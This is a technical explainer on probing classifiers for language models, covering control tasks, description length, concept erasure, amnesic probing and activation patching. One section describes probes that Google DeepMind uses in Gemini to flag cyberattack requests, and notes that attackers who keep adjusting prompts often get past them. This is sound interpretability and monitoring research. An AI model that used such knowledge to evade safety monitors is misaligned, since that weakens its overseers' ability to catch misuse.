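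Zhang and McCoy fitted the equation to several models, including Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using sentences built from this one template with 77 occupations and five verbs. Probes calculated directly from the fitted equation worked about as well as trained probes. For models designed to produce sentence vectors, the equation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors. For the three language models, they report only that it accounted for more than 60%, so a sizeable part of the hidden state may have some other form even for such simple sentences.

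## Why a high probe score can mislead

Most of the probes described so far clearly beat their baselines, so the properties they tested are decodable. But a probe can score well because it has memorised its labels, because the hidden states are rich enough to support almost any prediction, or because its dataset offers a shortcut. The model may also not need the property. Researchers have devised checks for all of these possibilities, though several of the checks are disputed.

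### Memorised labels

A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to. A probe for part of speech can therefore memorize a list, in which "keys" is a noun and "holds" is a verb, and score well even if the language model has learned nothing about nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorize such a list.

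A control task for part of speech gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task, drawn so that common tags stay common. Each word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so in "the dog saw the cat", "the" might be an adverb both times, "dog" a verb, "saw" a number and "cat" an adjective. The fact that "dog" and "cat" are both nouns doesn't help predict these tags. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess at words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

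Suppose two probes each label 1,000 words (the numbers are invented). Probe A gets 940 right on the real task and 600 on the control task, so its selectivity is 94 − 60 = 34 percentage points. Probe B gets 950 and 920 right, so its selectivity is 3 points. Probe B is slightly more accurate, but it memorises so well that it could have scored nearly as high without any grammatical information. Probe A memorises much less well, so more of its accuracy must come from how the hidden states group words.

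Hewitt and Liang ran the comparison on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labeled English text. They also tested probes that pick out each word's head in the dependency tree. In the control task for these probes, a given word always attaches to the same target, which is either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two hidden states by a learned matrix, is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

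| Probe, from Hewitt and Liang | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

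The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real parts of speech and 21.6 points higher on random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and restored much of the selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

The results for heads are harder to interpret. The multilayer probes have almost no selectivity, but they are 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about syntactic trees. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached its score by memorising.

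Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes for part of speech are more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer is closer to the embeddings, which makes individual words easier to recognise.

Another baseline is an untrained encoder, such as the copy of ELMo with random weights that Tenney and colleagues probed. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's embeddings through an untrained network, a linear probe still reached 96.3% on part of speech, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer, though with a selectivity of only 20.6. An untrained network preserves enough of its input for a probe to recover the word's identity and some information about neighbouring words. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2022 review, cites several other studies in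 which random features contained a good deal of decodable information. A score is therefore hard to judge without the same probe's score on an untrained model.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also object that the control task is unlike language, because it gives an ambiguous word such as "love" a single label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a control task, since the labels depend on the word's identity and the hidden states contain that information. In that study, a probe based on prompting had the lowest selectivity of three probes, but the other experiments suggested the opposite.

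Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. One solution is to shuffle the labels between sequences, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does when testing models on artificial tasks. When the label was whether a count was odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Memorisation is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents control tasks as the check on a probe's own capacity.

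### How much effort a score takes

A probe can learn random tags, but only with many examples and a large network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both requirements in the score. Their measure, description length, is a number of bits, and Fayyaz and colleagues calculate their compression scores from it.

In the online version, the sender and the receiver first divide the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue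 until all the labels have arrived. If there are $S$ blocks and the first holds $n_1$ labels, the total number of bits is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } s} \big[-\log_2 q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)\big]$$

where $h_j$ is a hidden state, $y_j$ is its correct label and $q_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $s$.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels to encode. The first 100 take 100 bits. If a probe trained on them always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the next 100 take 32 bits. If a probe trained on those 200 reaches 0.9, the remaining 800 take 122 bits. The total is 254 bits, compared with 1,000 without a probe. A probe that needed most of the data before it could predict the labels might end up just as accurate, but its total would be much higher.

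Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on part of speech with a probe that has two hidden layers.

| Layer of ELMo, from Voita and Titov | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115,000 | 717,000 |

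On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs tested, while description length, the number of bits needed, ranked them correctly for all ten. A second version of the measure also counts the bits needed to send the probe itself, and removes units that don't save more bits than they add. On ELMo's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

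Description length also separates trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. In the edge-probing version of part-of-speech tagging, accuracy was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a copy with random weights above the embeddings, but the untrained copy needed 53% more bits. Description length still depends on the choice of probe and dataset, as Belinkov points out, so, like accuracy, it is not an absolute measure of what a model has learned.

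### Why the amount of information is the wrong question

Pimentel and colleagues have a deeper objection, which concerns what probing is supposed to measure. They treat a probe as an estimate of the mutual information between a label $T$ and a hidden state $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the initial uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected loss is never below it. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a minimum for how much information the hidden state carries about the label, and a lower loss brings this minimum closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds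 the answer in the representation.

But if probing measures information, the result is known in advance. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it contains about something else. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ alone, so

$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

The data-processing inequality implies that BERT's hidden states cannot contain more information about a label $T$ than the sentence $S$ does. They also cannot contain less if no two sentences produce identical hidden states, which is a safe assumption for vectors of real numbers. The sentence can then in principle be computed from the hidden states. Applying the inequality to this reverse computation gives $I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;S)$, so the hidden states and the sentence contain the same amount of information about the label.

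The proof holds even if BERT has learned nothing. A perfect probe would score the same on a trained model, an untrained model that gives each input a distinct output, and the raw text. Its score would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of the model. Similarly, encrypting a text with a fixed key preserves all of its information.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments illustrate that real probes are far from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector whatever the context, in 11 languages. For grammatical relations in English, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. Probes on fastText left 1.00 bit and probes on BERT left 0.45. The difference, 12% of the total, was the largest for any of the languages. For part of speech, BERT did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it left more uncertainty than fastText, 0.36 bits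 against 0.23. With perfect probes that would be impossible, because BERT's hidden states identify the word, and anyone who knows the word can look up its fastText vector. The probes failed to extract all the information from a limited amount of data.

The usual reply is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues agree and recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction, though they point out that ease is hard to define. The reply makes sense because each layer of a language model can do only a limited amount of computation, so the form in which it receives information matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) traces the problem with ordinary mutual information to its assumption that the true probabilities are already known. Under that assumption, training data adds nothing and processing never helps,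 but machine learning depends on both.

Description length is one way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property, because it increases with the number of examples the probe needs. Belinkov mentions a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues in which properties that were easier to extract by this measure had more influence on a model's predictions. Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with a comparison like the one between BERT and fastText. This dispute over controls matters less than it seemed because, according to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that the two methods are almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

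If a probe's score is meant to show how easily information can be extracted, a low score is ambiguous too. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a model that stores each of $m$ features as a direction and adds up the directions of the features present in a text, at most $k$ at a time. A non-linear method can recover all the features from about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, but linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of $k$. A model can therefore store features linearly in a space too small for linear probes to read them accurately.

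*Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) reports that after researchers erased gender bias from BERT's word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy in separating stereotypically male from stereotypically female words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. But the words still clustered by stereotype. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60.

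### Linear probes and random features

The information argument allows probes of any complexity. A linear probe is much more limited, so researchers often take its success as a sign that the model has organised its representation around the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt argued in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026) that a large enough random network would also pass this test.

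Kutluozen and colleagues start from an established result about random features. Suppose an untrained network computes many random functions of its input, such as cosines with random frequencies. With enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input as closely as desired. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so it can succeed simply because there are many features. The theorem does not establish how many are needed in practice, so the researchers also ran a simulation.

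Each input in the simulation was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed, random step turned the pair into 256 cosines, and a small network turned the cosines into a vector. The researchers trained some networks so that a linear readout of the vector would recover the pair, and left others untrained. In networks at least about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the pair almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. But in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the vectors lay on a plane with the two numbers as its axes, while in untrained networks they lay on a surface that also curved through many dimensions the probe ignored.

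Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to tell these cases apart. Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards and measures how much of the vector $f(x)$ the property $z(x)$ can predict:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}$$

Here $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear prediction. A value of 1 means the vector contains only a linear copy of the property. With 1,024 units, the value was 0.99 for networks trained with the penalty, 0.78 for those trained without it and about 0.2 for untrained ones, even though a linear probe worked on all of them.

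The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, is the extent to which the directions of greatest variation are linear functions of the property. The top two directions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the network trained with the penalty and 25% in the untrained one. The third diagnostic is whether a probe trained under one set of conditions still works under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues used vision models for their tests of trained models and left language models to future work. Their main example is DINOv3, which they tested on cartoon scenes of people and animals drawn in two styles. A linear probe on DINOv3 explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions. On an untrained copy, a probe explained 33%, or 66% when better tuned. The positions, however, explained only 18% of the variation in DINOv3's vectors and 2% in the untrained copy's. Probes trained on one drawing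 style also transferred to the other much better with DINOv3 than with the untrained copy. Training had evidently produced real structure, though it was far from the flat plane in the simulation.

A property with a low reverse score can still be important. Grammatical number is one of many properties that BERT's hidden states represent, so it probably accounts for little of their variation, yet BERT chose the wrong verb form when Hao and Linzen reversed it. The diagnostics describe how a model arranges information, but not whether the model uses it.

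### Properties the model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected the pairs from a large dataset in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it cannot help a model classify the pairs. They trained models on the subset and, for comparison, on an equally large sample of the full dataset, then probed both for tense. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. The words that reveal tense or number differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising them would not have helped the probe.

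The probes did about equally well either way. The table shows the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property, from Ravichander and colleagues | Property varies in training (%) | Property never varies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. When they started from random embeddings, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network trained on the full dataset. But even with random embeddings, the probes did better than guessing, and again did about equally well whether or not the property varied in the training data.

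The clearest result came from an artificial task in which a recurrent network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it from the network's hidden states far more accurately than chance. Networks with fewer units encoded it less well, which suggests that models keep useless information when they have spare capacity.

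The models in the study were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. The experiment would also be hard to repeat on a language model's main task, because predicting words in ordinary text requires information about tense and number. Still, the study refutes the general inference that a model always uses the information a probe can decode from it, and Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

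### Shortcuts in the probe's data

Control tasks and untrained encoders do not protect against a misleading dataset. If texts with the same label tend to share a topic, the hidden states may really encode that topic, and a probe can use it to predict the label. Testing the probe on data from another source can show whether this is happening.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did this for language proficiency. They collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine datasets in seven languages, each graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They trained five kinds of probe on seven models, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the grade. Their baseline used only essay length and average sentence and word length. The score measures agreement with the true grades and penalises large errors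 more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When the training and test essays came from the same nine datasets, the probes averaged 0.587, and a baseline using three simple measures of length averaged 0.446. When the researchers trained on eight datasets and tested on the ninth, the probes fell to 0.379 and the baseline to 0.336. The probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Larger models and more complex probes did not solve the problem, and the best layer changed unpredictably.

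The uneven spread of grades across the datasets may explain the drop. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays have a grade above B1, the lower intermediate level, while 373 of the 488 essays in one of the English datasets do. A probe that recognises the language or the exam question can therefore guess the grade fairly well without measuring proficiency. The experiment cannot show which of these cues the probes used. Five of the nine datasets were the only ones in their language, so leaving one out also removed its language. The datasets also differ in how their graders worked, so some of the drop may reflect inconsistent labels. Not every probe fails this way. Wang and colleagues trained a grammaticality probe on artificially damaged sentences, and it also worked on benchmarks built by other methods.

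### Detectors and explanations

How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the probe. Researchers who use a probe to explain a model have to show that the model contains the property in a form it uses. A probe used only as a detector has to predict reliably on new data. It can do so even if the probe did some of the learning itself or the model doesn't use the property, but not if it relies on a shortcut that fails on that data.

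Google has put detectors of this kind into Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses hidden states that Gemini computes anyway, so it adds very little to the cost of serving a request, whereas checking every request with a second language model of similar size could double that cost. Harmful requests are difficult to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming.

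The probes' main problem was input length. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. For example, a probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt because the harmless tokens lower the average. Suppose a harmful passage of ten tokens scores 5 per token and harmless text scores −1 (invented numbers). In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses the passage. Probes that weight tokens with a softmax instead raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

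Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. After a small network has turned each token's hidden state into a vector $y_j$, the probe scores the tokens in several ways, each with its own learned vector $v_h$. It keeps the highest score for each and adds them up:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute a high score. A related version averages the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The researchers needed both a better design and varied training data to make the probes work across different kinds of input.

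The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for the clear cases and the language model for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, produced fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The new designs did little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

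## Testing whether a model uses what a probe can read

A probe has no effect on the language model, so testing whether the model uses a property requires an intervention. Researchers have done this with grammatical number in BERT. They stop the model at some layer, remove or reverse the property in the hidden states, and run the remaining layers on the altered states.

Almost any alteration to a model's internal representations does some damage, so a change in the output alone doesn't show that the model uses the targeted information. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. If they remove 30 directions to erase grammatical number, they also remove 30 random directions and count only the difference between the two results as evidence.

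### The mathematics of erasure

The simplest way to erase a property is to remove the direction $w$ that a linear probe has learned. Projection subtracts from each hidden state $h$ the part that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Their dot product is 10 and the squared length of $w$ is 25, so the formula subtracts $0.4w$ from $h$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. This vector's dot product with $w$ is zero, as it is for every projected state, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. The projection doesn't change the part of each state that is perpendicular to $w$.

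Removing a probe's direction from a model's states disables that probe, but a new probe can often recover the property from other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes these directions one after another. INLP trains a probe and projects the states onto its nullspace, the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. It then trains a new probe on the projected states and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. After 35 rounds on GloVe, an older model with one fixed vector per word, a linear classifier's accuracy in separating stereotypically male from stereotypically female words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

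INLP often removes more than it needs to. Each round takes out the direction that predicts the property best, which is not always the one whose removal hurts prediction most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the second kind of direction with a method called R-LACE. It treats erasure as a game between a probe with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that may remove only $k$ directions:

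$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta \cdot P h_n\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the probe's loss on label $y_n$. Training alternates between adjusting $\theta$ to lower the loss and adjusting $P$ to raise it. Projections are hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE relaxes the problem to include such averages.

The methods can differ greatly in how much they affect other predictions. In a test on short biographies, a probe predicted a person's gender from BERT's CLS vector with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 53.5%. R-LACE reduced this to 52.5% by removing one direction, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions for the same effect on gender, and accuracy on professions fell to 71.9%.

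*LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average state. With a convex loss, such as the one in the grammaticality probe, replacing a class's outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. So if all classes have the same average state, the probe would do at least as well by giving the same answer every time.

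LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

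The fraction measures how far a state leans towards one class, and the formula moves the state back along $\delta$ by that amount.

An invented example shows how this differs from INLP. Four hidden states have two components each. The first component represents tense, and the second represents grammatical number and is positive for plurals.

| Label | Hidden state | After one INLP step | After LEACE |
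|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Plural | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Singular | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Singular | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

A probe that uses only the second entry separates singular from plural, but two of the states are only 1 away from its boundary. With $w = (1, 1)$, all four are 1.41 away. Support vector machines, the probes in the original INLP experiments, favour wide margins and would learn this slanted direction. Removing it erases the tense of two states, and a second INLP step would reduce all four to (0, 0). LEACE leaves the tense entry unchanged and makes each plural state identical to the singular state with the same tense.

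The theorem covers only linear probes. If singulars lie at −1 and 1 on some direction and plurals at −3 and 3, both averages are zero, yet a probe that squares the value separates them perfectly. Its guarantee also holds only for the dataset as a whole. *Null It Out* gives the example that a probe might still recover gender among nurses after erasure has hidden it across all the professions in the data. If most plurals in the data were in the present tense, LEACE would also have to change the tense entry. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that gives the same linear guarantee but preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the labels of a chosen task.

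### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT needs each of six linguistic properties to predict words. They erased each property from the final layer's hidden states and had BERT predict the words from what remained. In the first experiment, the words were visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

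| Property, from Elazar and colleagues | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
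| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Part of speech clearly matters for word prediction. With 12 tags, erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random removal. Phrase boundaries are just as clearly decodable, since guessing gives only 59%, but erasing them did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word prediction after erasure was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish a general relationship, but the phrase-boundary result extends Ravichander and colleagues' finding to a transformer, whose output step does not seem to depend on everything a probe can decode.

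Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the important properties, but their comparison with random removal hardly supports this. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, and removing as many random dimensions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, with the words masked, INLP and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%.

A second control checks whether INLP removed only the intended property. The researchers attached the correct labels to the erased states and retrained the output step. If INLP had removed nothing else, accuracy should recover. It rose to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

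The experiment with masked words also shows that BERT relies on part of speech more to predict conjunctions and determiners than to predict nouns. Erasing part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The smaller drop for nouns makes sense, because knowing that a missing word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, while only a few words are determiners.

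The erasure method affects the conclusions. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time, with 18 tags. Probes could still do better than guessing after INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE needed to remove only 17 to prevent this. The effect of erasure was strongest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, although they used INLP.

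Because LEACE does so little damage, it can erase a property at every layer in turn. In the decoder-only model LLaMA-30B, erasing linear part-of-speech information this way raised the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing random directions changed nothing. For Pythia-12B, the number rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random directions. A predictor that relies only on how common each token is would need 2.66 bits per byte on the same text. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so some of the increase for Pythia must come from other damage.

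### Grammatical number as a positive case

Predicting words in general involves many properties at once. Lasri and colleagues tested BERT on verb agreement, which suits erasure better because choosing between "goes" and "go" requires information about number. Their controls also give much clearer results than those for grammatical relations. At layer 1, using INLP to remove 51 directions from the noun's hidden state lowered agreement accuracy by 32 points, while removing 51 random directions had no measurable effect. At layer 11, erasing 26 directions at the masked verb lowered accuracy by 33 points, compared with 1 point for random directions. Random removal never lowered accuracy by more than a point in any of the 12 layers.

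Random directions are a weak control in one respect, because most of them probably carry little information that the model uses. The verb directions are a stronger control, because BERT uses them elsewhere. Erasing them at the noun did almost no harm.

### Objections to erasure

Linear erasure leaves information that nonlinear classifiers can recover. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to guessing on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and after R-LACE similar classifiers exceeded 90%. The layers of a language model that follow an erasure are also nonlinear, so they could use what remains. This makes a negative result ambiguous, because BERT might still have had access to phrase boundaries in some nonlinear form. A positive result is less vulnerable to this problem, since leftover information would reduce the effect of erasure. Methods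 such as *Shielded Representations* (2023) use nonlinear probes to find what to erase, but *LEACE* notes that earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure, fitted to one type of classifier, did not protect well against others.

Positive results have a different weakness, because erasure may remove features that merely correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe that maximises its margin will also use features of the main task if they help to separate the examples closest to the boundary, as the slanted probe does in the four-state example. This happens even if the property has its own features and these are enough for perfect accuracy.

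Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that it should not have affected. One judged whether a sentence contradicts another. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" are common in contradictions, so the researchers trained the classifier only on examples in which negation did not vary and so could not help it predict the label. Erasing negation should then have made no difference. But when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data that INLP used, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation. The random control does not reveal this error, because random directions have no special connection to the task. The classifier was not reduced to guessing when the two labels were uncorrelated, so balancing the data for the probe is a partial remedy.

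The third objection is that erasure may produce hidden states unlike any the model normally computes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) points out that every English noun has grammatical number, so no sentence corresponds to a state with number erased. Switching the number from singular to plural avoids this problem, since "boy" can become "boys".

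Canby and colleagues compared the two approaches on BERT using validation probes, trained separately from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness ($C$) measures how fully the intervention made the intended change. If the aim is to turn a singular into a plural, completeness is the probability $p$ that the validation probe gives to "plural". If the aim is to erase number, $p$ should be 0.5, and completeness is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$. If $p$ is still 0.9 after erasure, completeness is only 0.2. A second score, preservation ($S$), measures how little the intervention affects the number of another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". (The paper calls this selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either score is low.

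| Method, from Canby and colleagues (final layer) | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | reverses, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep had the strongest effect on behaviour. Under most settings, BERT's share of correct verb forms fell from 98.6% to almost zero. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each state to the opposite side of the boundary instead of onto it, so the difference in their effects comes from reversing what the probe reads rather than erasing it. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods, which follow the gradient of a small neural network, did better in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did better in layers 10 to 12.

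INLP and R-LACE may have low completeness either because information about number remains or because the validation probes are inaccurate on erased states, which were absent from their training data. Canby and colleagues favour the second explanation and attribute the problem to the idea of a state without number rather than to any particular method.

Canby and colleagues also offer two replies to Kumar and colleagues. The first is that earlier critics had shown only that a model can be retrained to use an erased property, which is weak evidence about what the original model does. This doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, which kept the classifier frozen. The second is that the critics had tested only linear erasure. The results support this reply, since the reversal methods were more complete and more reliable. That evidence comes from one model and one task, but the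 same kind of evaluation now exists for larger models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces another reversal method, HDMI, which achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and was more reliable than AlterRep and the gradient methods in all but one set of sentences.

### Activation patching

Researchers can also avoid artificial states by using a real one from another sentence. This technique is called activation patching, causal tracing or interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's internal activations with those saved from a run on a different input.

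Suppose a decoder-only model has to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The experiment takes three runs. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, uses "source prompt" for the prompt that provides the state and "target prompt" for the one that receives it.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and save its hidden states.
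2. Run it on the target prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and record the logit difference, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is" before the softmax.
3. Run the target prompt again, replace the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one, let the remaining layers run, and record the logit difference again.

The size of the effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

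$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 for the source, −4 for the target and 1.25 after the patch (invented numbers), the effect is $5.25/7 = 0.75$.

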